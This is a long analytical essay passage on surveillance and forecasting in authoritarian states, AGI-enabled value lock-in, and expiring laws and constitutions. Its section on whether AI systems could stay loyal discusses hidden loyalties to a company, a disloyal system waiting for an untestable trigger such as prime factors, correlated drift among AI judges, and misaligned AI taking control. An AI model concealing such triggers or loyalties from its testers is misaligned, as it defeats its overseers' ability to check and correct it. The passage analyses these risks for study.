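Chinese police have gone further in Xinjiang, a northwestern region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million people or more in camps that they called education and training centres. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, to help choose whom to investigate.

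Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and reverse-engineered it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app collected details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It flagged people as suspicious if they used an unusual amount of electricity, often avoided their front door or used a phone registered to someone else. Officials then had to investigate them and report back.

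In the parts of the system the analysts could examine, the rules were simple conditions, less sophisticated than the word "predictive" suggests. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an official to find out why. The platform may do more elaborate analysis elsewhere, but the app sorts individuals and shows no sign of forecasting where or when unrest would occur.

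No one outside the government has been able to measure how often the platform was right to flag someone. According to a leaked official bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps and criminally detained another 706. Nobody can find out what the people sent to the camps would have done if they had stayed free.

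Nearly all such suspicions are probably wrong, even if the system is much better than its rules imply, because so few people plan violence. Suppose 1,000 adults out of 10 million were planning violence, and a system had the same accuracy for people that the Task Force's model had for countries. It would flag about 860 of the 1,000, along with 1.9 million people who were planning nothing. A police force that has to justify each arrest to a court could do little with that list. But prediction this poor can still give a government a great deal of control if it doesn't care about false alarms. It could prevent most of the violence by locking up everyone on the list, including the 1.9 million innocent people.

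In 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had searched 1.2 million phones over nine months for files on a list of supposedly extremist material. More than half of the matching files that the organisation analysed were ordinary religious content. In 2025 an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had provided much of the technology behind Chinese police surveillance.

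Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared the platform with five systems from other countries, including licence-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared some features, such as police using data that governments had collected for other purposes and staff ignoring the rules for human oversight. They compared how governments design and supervise such systems, so their findings don't show how accurate the platform's warnings were. The comparison suggests that a democracy could assemble many of the same parts, which is one reason some governments have passed laws against certain kinds of predictive policing.

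### Does repression ruin a ruler's information?

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a dictator's dilemma in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn from what they say. Officials also have reasons to hide the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

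On this view, better forecasting software would not help much, because a forecast based on false reports will be false. The reply is that surveillance makes the reports unnecessary. Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that nobody would have trouble foreseeing revolts if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads". Phone records and cameras might be the closest substitute. For example, phone records can show that a woman who praises the government to a pollster visits a banned church, and officials in the capital can see a crowd outside the town hall even if the mayor reports that the city is calm.

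Surveillance can also target local officials. The Xinjiang app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and let their supervisors check on them. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that news reports of local unrest also help the central government by revealing what local governments would prefer to hide, which may be why censors allow many of these reports.

This answers the argument about officials better than the argument about the public. An official can't easily hide a crowd from a camera, but people who know they are being watched can change what they do as well as what they say, for example by no longer going to church or by leaving their phones at home. And when an app scores officials on how many suspicious people they investigate, they have a reason to treat more people as suspicious, even without good grounds.

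In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to test how repression affects AI systems' ability to recognise criticism of the government. The systems were less accurate when earlier repression had removed more of this criticism from the data they learned from. Their accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. More data from the same censored environment did not easily solve the problem. Writing from outside that environment helped, but a government that controlled the whole world would have no such source.

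Even a ruler who knew everyone's thoughts would have trouble predicting the date of a revolt. In the ten-person town, the revolt depended on one man's reaction to an event that had not yet happened. But the ruler could learn how fragile the situation was. A town where everyone has a threshold of 5 is as quiet as one with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but five people, rather than one, would have to change their minds before the rest joined in. A ruler who could tell the two towns apart would know when to make concessions or whom to arrest. It is unknown whether surveillance can reveal thresholds that well, because no government has published a test.

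### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an Urumqi apartment block killed ten people, according to the official count. The city had been under COVID restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had kept residents from escaping and fire engines from getting close. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day. Over the weekend, people demonstrated in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper. In Shanghai some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

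China's surveillance system failed to prevent the country's most widespread political protests in decades, which began in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, its most heavily watched region. The protests largely fit Kuran's model. Lockdowns had given people across the country the same grievance, and videos of the first crowds showed them that others were willing to act. Holding up blank paper was also a little safer than holding up a slogan, which made joining easier.

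The police were much better at suppressing the protests than at forecasting them. They flooded the protest sites with officers, checked people's phones in the street and used location data and facial recognition to trace those who had attended. Some protesters who had worn masks received calls from the police within days, and the street demonstrations soon ended.

On 7 December the government abandoned most of its COVID controls. It is unclear how much the protests contributed. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and the virus was spreading faster than officials could trace it. The protests may have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. But the reversal was so abrupt that hospitals and pharmacies were unprepared for the wave of infections that followed, which suggests the leadership had not planned it far in advance.

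One episode can't settle how well the government forecasts unrest. Outsiders can't count the protests it foresaw and prevented, and leaders may have ignored warnings they received. Still, a government that had accurately predicted demonstrations on this scale would probably have eased the lockdowns sooner or had more police in place. The evidence from November 2022 is consistent with the procurement data in showing that the authorities were good at finding people who had protested, with little sign that they could predict when large numbers of people would protest.

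The Party stayed in power by arresting some protesters and dropping the policy they hated. Protests have continued on a smaller scale. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has recorded thousands of incidents since 2022, many over unpaid wages or unfinished housing. The 2022 arrests required many thousands of officers willing to make them. Automated police and armies loyal to one ruler could remove the need for such officers.

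## An institution run by advanced AI: the argument for very long lock-in

Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who have wishes of their own, grow old and sometimes change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace all these people. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think an institution staffed by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

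They claim only that people could build such an institution with enough investment, and say little about whether anyone will. They also don't assume that AI becomes far more intelligent than people, because they think human-level systems would be enough.

### How the institution would work

The founders would begin by recording what they want. Written rules do this badly because they don't cover questions that nobody had thought of when they were written. The Bible, for example, contains too little for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about the dilemmas that modern technology raises. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, which might be an AI system that has questioned the founders at length about difficult cases, or a digital copy of a founder's brain if that becomes possible. Later officials could then ask it new questions.

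Keeping the record free of errors would be fairly easy. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1), and each copy has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a given year. Once a year, the institution resets all the copies to the value most of them hold. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 80 million years with nine. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. If the copies are in different parts of the world, an earthquake can destroy only a few of them, and the institution can replace those from the rest.

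Other AI systems would act on the stored values as administrators, soldiers and engineers. The founders would therefore have to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that solving an easier version would be enough for this institution. Its systems wouldn't have to be superhuman, and because it could ban rival AI, it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. Small deviations might also be tolerable. A system that exists to stop people using weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to judge every borderline case as its makers would.

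Even loyal systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their values. The institution could guard against this by consulting fresh copies of the original mind. Suppose the founders gave every person one vote, and centuries later somebody can copy a digital person a million times overnight. To decide whether each copy gets a vote, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and let them discuss it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

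If the copies' answers depend on the order in which they heard the facts, the institution will know that its procedure is unreliable. It could then pick a mediocre but safe option and keep its systems away from the argument that caused the inconsistency. An institution very concerned about drift could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

AI systems that had learned little would supervise those that had learned a lot. For example, an AI engineer might spend a year on a design while copies that had spent only a few days on the subject approved each step. The institution would also test its staff in simulated crises and often reset them to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment could be a moral catastrophe if AI systems have interests, but they discuss it because unscrupulous founders might not care.

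Finally, the institution would need to be so far ahead militarily and economically that nobody could overthrow it. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping to settle uninhabited parts of space. It might not need to control much else.

At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and AGI could make the world much richer.

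The paper expresses the most confidence about storing values and maintaining dominance. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal, because it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. It concludes that, barring an encounter with aliens, it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Why past governments fell

Finnveden and colleagues name four common causes of instability in past governments, and argue that advanced AI could remove each of them.

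| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and fell after 12 years | A world government, or one power far stronger than all others |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao died | Medicine that ends ageing, or AI rulers with backup copies |
| New technologies and ways of organising society | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
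| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI soldiers and police, and enough surveillance to stop everyone else |

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. His view is compatible with Sandberg's estimate that ageing makes little difference to how long the average dictator rules. Most dictators fall before they grow old, but Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and their successors had different ideas.

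Some of the remedies depend on others. A world government has no foreign enemies, but it may still face rebels in every country. If it relies on human soldiers to fight them, those soldiers may desert it.

### Other ways to hold on to power

MacAskill starts from the same AI institution and adds several mechanisms for lock-in. Some would give people alive today more control over the future. For example, if Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. People might also design their successors. A dictator who could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, might rule a population that sincerely supported the regime and needed little surveillance. Believers might even modify themselves so that no evidence could shake their faith and they would never want to undo the change.

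MacAskill lists other mechanisms that would remove sources of disruption, including technological maturity, a worldwide concentration of power, and a lasting advantage for defenders. A lasting defensive advantage could freeze the balance of power without a world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems may be easy to defend because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The groups that settled space first might then keep their territory indefinitely.

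Two countries could also bind each other by building their military AI systems to obey a treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that such a treaty could stay in force even if both sides came to regret it. Neither side would need to forecast anything after signing.

### Lock-in among other long-run trajectories

These arguments belong to a wider literature on how present actions might affect the distant future. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes the world's "development trajectory" as a set of graphs showing how wealth, happiness, technology and so on change over time. Some actions move the world along these curves faster, as Thomas Edison did by inventing the light bulb before somebody else would have. A trajectory change alters the curves themselves. The writing of the US Constitution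 is an example, because different framers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to amend.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists lock-in among the lasting changes that AI might bring. Some of these changes, such as the end of all disease, could last without anyone holding on to power.

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) considers four kinds of future, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, goes through a technological transformation, or expands into space. It concludes that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes. An AI institution that halted all progress would combine two of these futures, a technological transformation followed by a new status quo. It would still have to leave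 Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Beckstead doubts that people can aim for particular trajectory changes. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, and even when a decision is clearly important, as with the Constitution, people can't easily tell in advance which measures would do the most good. He therefore favours broad improvements, such as better education and political systems.

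Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states the difficulty more exactly. Let S be a state of the world that matters, such as having just institutions, and let O₁ and O₂ be two actions someone could take. The influence of the choice on whether S holds at time t is

|Pr(S at t | O₁) − Pr(S at t | O₂)|

This influence can last a very long time when the outcome is trivial. Someone who shines a laser into the sky can be fairly confident that its light will still be crossing a given region of space in a billion years. Influence over outcomes that matter may fade. If a reform has a 2 percent chance each year of being undone and never restored, its chance of surviving for a thousand years is about 1 in 600 million. Lock-in would prevent this by bringing the yearly chance of being undone close to zero.

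### How much prediction could contribute

A government with a 2 percent annual hazard rate lasts 50 years on average, because the average lifetime is 1 divided by the hazard rate. If surprises account for half the hazard and foresight eliminates that half, the average rises to 100 years. Much longer lifetimes require removing nearly all of the hazard.

| Share of the hazard removed | Yearly hazard rate | Average lifetime |
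|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50 years |
| 50% | 1% | 100 years |
| 90% | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 99% | 0.02% | 5,000 years |
| 99.995% | 0.0001% | 1 million years |

Foresight alone could make institutions last a million years on average only if surprises caused all but one in 20,000 of their failures. History doesn't support that, because rulers also lost power through death and defeat in war.

But prediction becomes much more valuable once other dangers are gone. Suppose invasion, succession, rebellion and surprises each contribute 0.5 percentage points of the 2 percent, and better forecasts remove 90 percent of the surprises.

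| Average lifetime | With old forecasts | With better forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All four causes present | 50 years | 65 years |
| Only surprises remain | 200 years | 2,000 years |

The same forecasts add 15 years in the first case and 1,800 in the second. This supports treating prediction as one mechanism among several, as MacAskill does. The causes are separate in this example, but in practice a government might also use forecasts to prevent a rebellion or prepare for an invasion.

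An AI institution would also use prediction differently from the rulers in the historical cases. If rebels had no chance of defeating it, it would have little need to predict revolts, but it would need to predict how its own AI systems would behave. It could make conditional forecasts by putting a system through a simulated crisis to see what it would do in a real one. It could also save the system's state, change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a society. Its most important forecasts might therefore be much more reliable than any forecast of a revolt or an election.

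Even when the institution consulted the stored mind, it would be making a kind of conditional forecast about what the founders would have wanted in a situation they never saw.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In MacAskill's escape-velocity scenario, a government's terms last 10, 20, 40 years and so on. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each. Twenty terms cover about 10 million years, and the chance of completing them all is

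0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the government also halves the risk from each term to the next, its chance of never failing at all is

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90

The table adds two other patterns.

| Risk of failing in each term | Chance of completing 20 terms | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 36% | 0 |
| 5%, then 2.5%, 1.67%, 1.25% (5% divided by the number of the term) | 83% | 0 |
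| 5%, then 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% (halving) | 90% | 90% |
| 50%, then 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% (halving) | 29% | 29% |

The government has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all its terms add up to a finite number. Risks that start at 5 percent and halve each term add up to 10 percent. The risks in the second row fall too slowly, so their total grows without limit and the government is certain to fail eventually.

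If the risk starts at 5 percent and keeps halving, about half the total chance of failure falls in the first ten years. People who wanted to stop such a government would have their best opportunity then. MacAskill warns that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

Even a constant 5 percent risk per term requires the yearly risk to fall to about 1 in 100 million by the twentieth term, which lasts more than five million years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation in a century, or about 1 in a million in a year. The government's total yearly risk must be below that by the fourteenth term. The paper argues that an AI institution could manage this, because the worst asteroids and eruptions of the last 100 million years did most of their global damage by filling the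 sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

The risk would keep falling only if the dangers the government had removed did not return and new ones became steadily rarer. MacAskill expects new dangers to become rarer as inventors run out of major technologies to discover. The government's own security measures would also have to be safe. For instance, if it ran every army and power station through one computer network, a single fault might disable them all at once.

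The government could not confirm from its own history that the risk had become so small. After a thousand years without a failure, its yearly risk of failure could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million years without a failure. The government would have to rely on simulations and theory instead, which might leave out whatever eventually destroyed it.

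A group might reach escape velocity without long-range forecasts. MacAskill's example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States were the first to develop superintelligent AI and built institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future without foreseeing AI.

### Could the AI systems stay loyal?

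Much of the argument depends on solving alignment, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that people might not solve it in time, or ever. They argue that ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue in that case, because AI systems with unintended goals would take control. The future might then still be locked in, but to values that no human chose.

The AI could also be loyal to the wrong people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how a company might build AI systems that seem to serve a government but secretly serve the company's leaders. Safeguards against drift would then preserve this hidden loyalty as well as they would have preserved the official values.

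Several of those safeguards also assume that the systems go wrong independently. If nine AI judges each have an independent 1 percent chance of drifting, a majority will drift about once in 80 million cases. But if any argument that corrupts one judge would corrupt all nine, the chance of a majority drifting is still 1 percent. Judges that began as copies of the same mind are likely to share its weaknesses. The institution could give them different experiences and information, but it would have to guess which differences mattered.

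Tests have a similar weakness, because a disloyal system might wait for a signal that its testers can't produce. For example, it might plan to rebel only when someone shows it the two prime factors of an enormous number. The system can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may be unable to find them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests examining the system's internal computations for such plans, and says that an institution willing to pay for it could, more likely than not, eventually build AI transparent enough for this. That is a reasonable hope, but it falls well short of the near-perfect reliability that a million years of lock-in would require.

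### Rivals with forecasts of their own

A government gains little from good forecasts if its rivals have equally good ones. Hadshar lists several developments that could keep power spread out. For example, progress might slow and let other companies catch up, or competition might give the public access to very capable AI.

The opposite could happen if AI speeds up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model in which two economies follow the same path but one is a step ahead. If output at time t is e raised to the power t², the leader's output divided by the follower's is

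e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

This ratio is about 20 at time 1 and about 150 at time 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would stay at about 2.7. An early lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if the growth rate keeps rising and the follower can't copy the leader.

The institution could also arise without a race. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's major powers agreeing to create it, perhaps because each prefers a permanent compromise to the risk of losing. If all sides had good forecasts, they might reach such an agreement more easily.

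### Technologies nobody foresees

Before technological maturity, any ruler may face an invention that nobody expected, because Popper's argument that people cannot predict the growth of knowledge still applies. AI could also make this period unusually turbulent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that if the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. A ruler who could once foresee technological change ten years ahead might then foresee it only one year ahead. The first and riskiest term of an escape-velocity government would probably fall in this period.

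Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution wouldn't need to foresee each invention. With so many loyal AI workers, it could copy or counter almost anything a weak opponent built. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure that this holds for cyberattacks, which might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world. Better AI is another possible exception. If the institution kept an older kind of AI because it was more loyal, somebody might build a better kind, so the institution would have to police research.

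This answer works only after the institution is dominant. It doesn't help a government that is still trying to get there.

### Hanson's case for continued competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it works less well over time. Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another. Hanson thinks a single power could take over the world only if one AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead, which he doubts will happen.

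The proposal for an AI institution answers part of this. Firms change partly because new people join them, whereas an AI institution could restore its original mind at any time. An agreement between major powers could also create a dominant institution without a sudden leap. The point about software is harder to answer. Old programs often fail because their environment has changed, and an exact copy of an old mind might cope just as badly with a world its makers never imagined. The institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but that would mean giving up growth and discovery.

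Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a possible "evolutionary future", in which continued competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of not arising, given that the ones before it did not arise. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. In a footnote, Assadi adds that choosing the future would also require knowing a great deal about the long-run effects of actions, and doubts whether people can learn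 enough.

Finnveden and colleagues mention that competition might stop selecting between values if AI systems were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. Even then, a group that spends half its wealth on art or leisure would grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so values that call for such spending would still be at some disadvantage.

Hanson also expects any power on Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This counts against permanent lock-in, but a billion years is far longer than the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about.

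Hanson's more practical worry is that a central power strong enough to limit competition would be the most likely cause of lock-in. MacAskill has proposed a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, and Hanson thinks enforcing it could create such a power. MacAskill seems to recognise a similar danger in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero but make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a full future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without that government and 0.95 with it.

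### Rulers who stay open to change

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator able to lock in the future might instead give up power or think hard about what is right. He considers this less likely than it would be in a freer world, because a dictator never has to hear opposing views or justify a decision to anyone. Staying in power also helps rulers promote whatever they value, so they have a reason to keep extending their rule.

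Leaders may also want stability for ordinary reasons. If AGI makes wars and political upheavals come much faster, they might have to make society far more stable just to live out their own lives. Finnveden and colleagues point out that leaders would then already have done much of what permanent stability requires.

Lock-in also becomes more likely over time if a society can give up openness but cannot undo lock-in. Suppose an open society has a 0.1 percent chance each year of choosing a permanent arrangement. The chance that it has done so is 63 percent after a thousand years and more than 99 percent after five thousand.

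The escape-velocity calculation can also apply to openness. If a society used each period of freedom to make a permanent takeover less likely in the next, it might stay open indefinitely. It would have to lock in some rules, such as those that protect voting, to keep the rest open. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes.

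## Laws that expire: keeping institutions open to change

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, proposed that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after 19 years. He argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that the earth belongs to the living and the dead have no rights over it, so a generation can bind only itself.

### Jefferson's calculation

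Since people are born and die every day, Jefferson had to decide when one generation gives way to the next. He chose the point at which half the adults alive when a law passed have died.

Jefferson took his figures from the French naturalist Buffon, who had published a table of 23,994 deaths by age. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, in which people died at the ages in the table. It would always have 348,417 people over 21, and half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years.

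Jefferson's number depends on the median age of adults. After T years, the survivors among today's adults will be everyone aged 21 + T or over. The society's mix of ages never changes, so half of today's adults will have died when 21 + T equals the median adult age. Jefferson's answer implies a median of 39 years and 8 months.

Laws would last longer if people lived longer. If everyone came of age at 18 and died at 82, the median adult would be 50, with 32 years left to live, so laws would last 32 years. If medicine ended ageing, as in some lock-in scenarios, laws might last for centuries. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

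Jefferson worried most about debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa, paying nothing for 19 years, and promising 12.5 percent a year forever after. Most of the people who spent the money would be dead before the first payment. These terms are close to an ordinary 5 percent loan with the payments postponed, because a debt that grows at 5 percent for 19 years reaches about 2.5 times its original size, and 5 percent of that is about 12.6 percent of the sum borrowed.

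He also answered the objection that people can repeal any law they dislike. Legislatures represent people unequally, factions take them over and bribes corrupt them, so a law may survive even when most people want it repealed. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters have to find a majority to renew it.

### Madison's reply

Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and that some debts, such as those taken on to defeat an invader, benefit people not yet born. Because most property rights depend on ordinary laws, he argued, property would lose value as those laws neared expiry, and people who wanted to restore the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. A constitution that lapsed might leave the country with no government, and one revised so often would never gain the respect that comes with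 age.

Madison also replied that if factions and vetoes make it hard to repeal a bad law, as Jefferson argued, they make it hard to renew a good one too. Suppose a country has 80 good laws and 20 bad ones, and its legislature passes only 40 percent of the measures it should. Without expiry dates, it repeals 8 of the bad laws and 12 survive. With expiry dates, all 20 bad laws might lapse, but so would 48 of the good ones. Expiry would then be worthwhile only if a typical bad law did more than four times as much harm as a typical good law did good.

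Madison preferred to assume that people consent to an old law if they don't object to it. This consent is weak if objecting has no effect. But he noted that majority rule also depends on assumed consent, because nobody born into a society has expressly agreed to be outvoted.

He was right about debts and about laws that people plan their lives around. His fear that a country would be left without a government is a weaker objection, because a country can review its constitution on a fixed date and keep the old one in force during the review.

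### Reviews and expiry dates in practice

Fourteen American states regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Michigan must ask every 16 years, and its existing constitution stays in force unless voters approve a new one (CBS News, *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means*, 2026). Michigan voters rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010, and again in November 2026, when about three-quarters of the votes in an early count were against it (WKAR, *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions*, 2026). New Yorkers rejected a convention in 2017, and voters in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire did so in 2022.

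Some of these voters were probably content with their constitution, while others feared what a convention might do. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that unions, environmental groups and politicians from both main parties in New York warned that wealthy interests could use a convention to weaken existing rights. In Alaska, one opposition group raised more than $4.5 million, according to AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. People may vote against a review that puts every provision at risk at once, even if they dislike parts of the constitution.

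The rule for counting votes can matter as much as the review date. Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election to approve a constitutional convention, so the many voters who skipped the question had the same effect as those who voted no. In 1960 voters changed the rule to count only those who answered the question. They approved a convention the next year, and it wrote the constitution that Michigan still uses.

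Expiry dates on individual laws have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until it let them lapse in 2020. Congress also let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it. Most of the surveillance powers outlived their deadline, contrary to Jefferson's hopes for expiry dates, while the end of the weapons ban is the sort of loss Madison feared.

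An expiry date doesn't restrain people who control its renewal. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to end in 1937. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and their parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

Temporary terms can also make agreements easier to reach. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took another four. Forethought credits the interim terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

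### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions end fairly soon even without an expiry date. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutional systems in independent countries between 1789 and 2006 and estimated an average life of 17 years. Half were likely to end by age 18, and only 19 percent to reach 50. The summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years, the same as the term Jefferson proposed.

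The average varies widely by region. In 2025 the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones calculated averages of 43 years for Western Europe and North America and 15 years for Latin America and the Caribbean. None of the 25 countries in the first group has written a new constitution this century. His figures count the present age of constitutions still in force, and date Britain's largely unwritten one from 1689, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier estimates.

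A dictator could comply with Jefferson's rule and stay in power by issuing a new constitution at each deadline. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, many of them under authoritarian governments. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy under an amended version of the constitution that the dictator Augusto Pinochet had introduced in 1980.

Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. In their model, an easily amended constitution had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for a rigid one. If the risk were the same every year, the annual chance of a constitution ending would be about 0.7 percent if it was easy to amend and 4 percent if it was rigid. The likely reason is that leaders who can't amend a rule that frustrates them may get rid of the whole constitution. In 1937 Brazil's president,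 Getúlio Vargas, replaced a three-year-old constitution that would have prevented his re-election.

Founders who forbid all amendments may therefore shorten the life of the constitution they want to preserve. But an easily amended constitution may survive only because leaders can change its terms. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have all secured amendments that let them run again. So a constitution's age is poor evidence of lock-in.

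### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will later learn more about what the area is worth, they have an extra reason to wait, because developing it now takes away their chance to use that knowledge. In a similar result the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither argument assumes that people dislike risk.

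Suppose a permanent institution is worth 100 if its founders are right about it and −100 if they are wrong. If they wait a year they will find out which, but anything they gain a year later counts for 10 percent less. If p is the probability that they are right, committing now is worth

100p − 100(1 − p)

and waiting is worth

0.9 × 100p

because they will go ahead only if the answer is favourable.

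| Chance that the founders are right | Value of committing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 54 |
| 91% | 82 | 82 |
| 99% | 98 | 89 |

The founders do better to commit if the chance is above about 91 percent. Better forecasts could therefore encourage lock-in even if nobody wants power for its own sake, because people who are sure of the future see no reason to wait. This is harmless if their confidence is justified. But suppose they believe the chance is 99 percent when the evidence supports only 60. They will commit because they expect to gain 9 points, although at 60 percent the expected result is a loss of 34.

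Waiting is useful only if people learn from it. Suppose a year of study gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. At 60 percent confidence, waiting is worth 36, still more than committing. If the study is right 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth 18 and the founders should commit.

An expiry clause lets the founders start at once and still learn whether the institution is good. Suppose it yields 10 a year for ever if it is good and −10 a year if it is bad. At the same discount, these add up to 100 and −100. The founders set the institution up for one year and renew it only if it proves good. At 60 percent confidence, they expect 2 from the trial year and 54 from the possible renewal, or 56 in all. At 99 percent, they expect 98.9, slightly more than the 98 from committing permanently.

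This assumes that politicians always make the right decision about renewal. Let f be the chance that a good institution lapses by mistake, and g the chance that a bad one wins renewal anyway. The expiry clause then improves on a permanent commitment by

90 × [(1 − p)(1 − g) − p × f]

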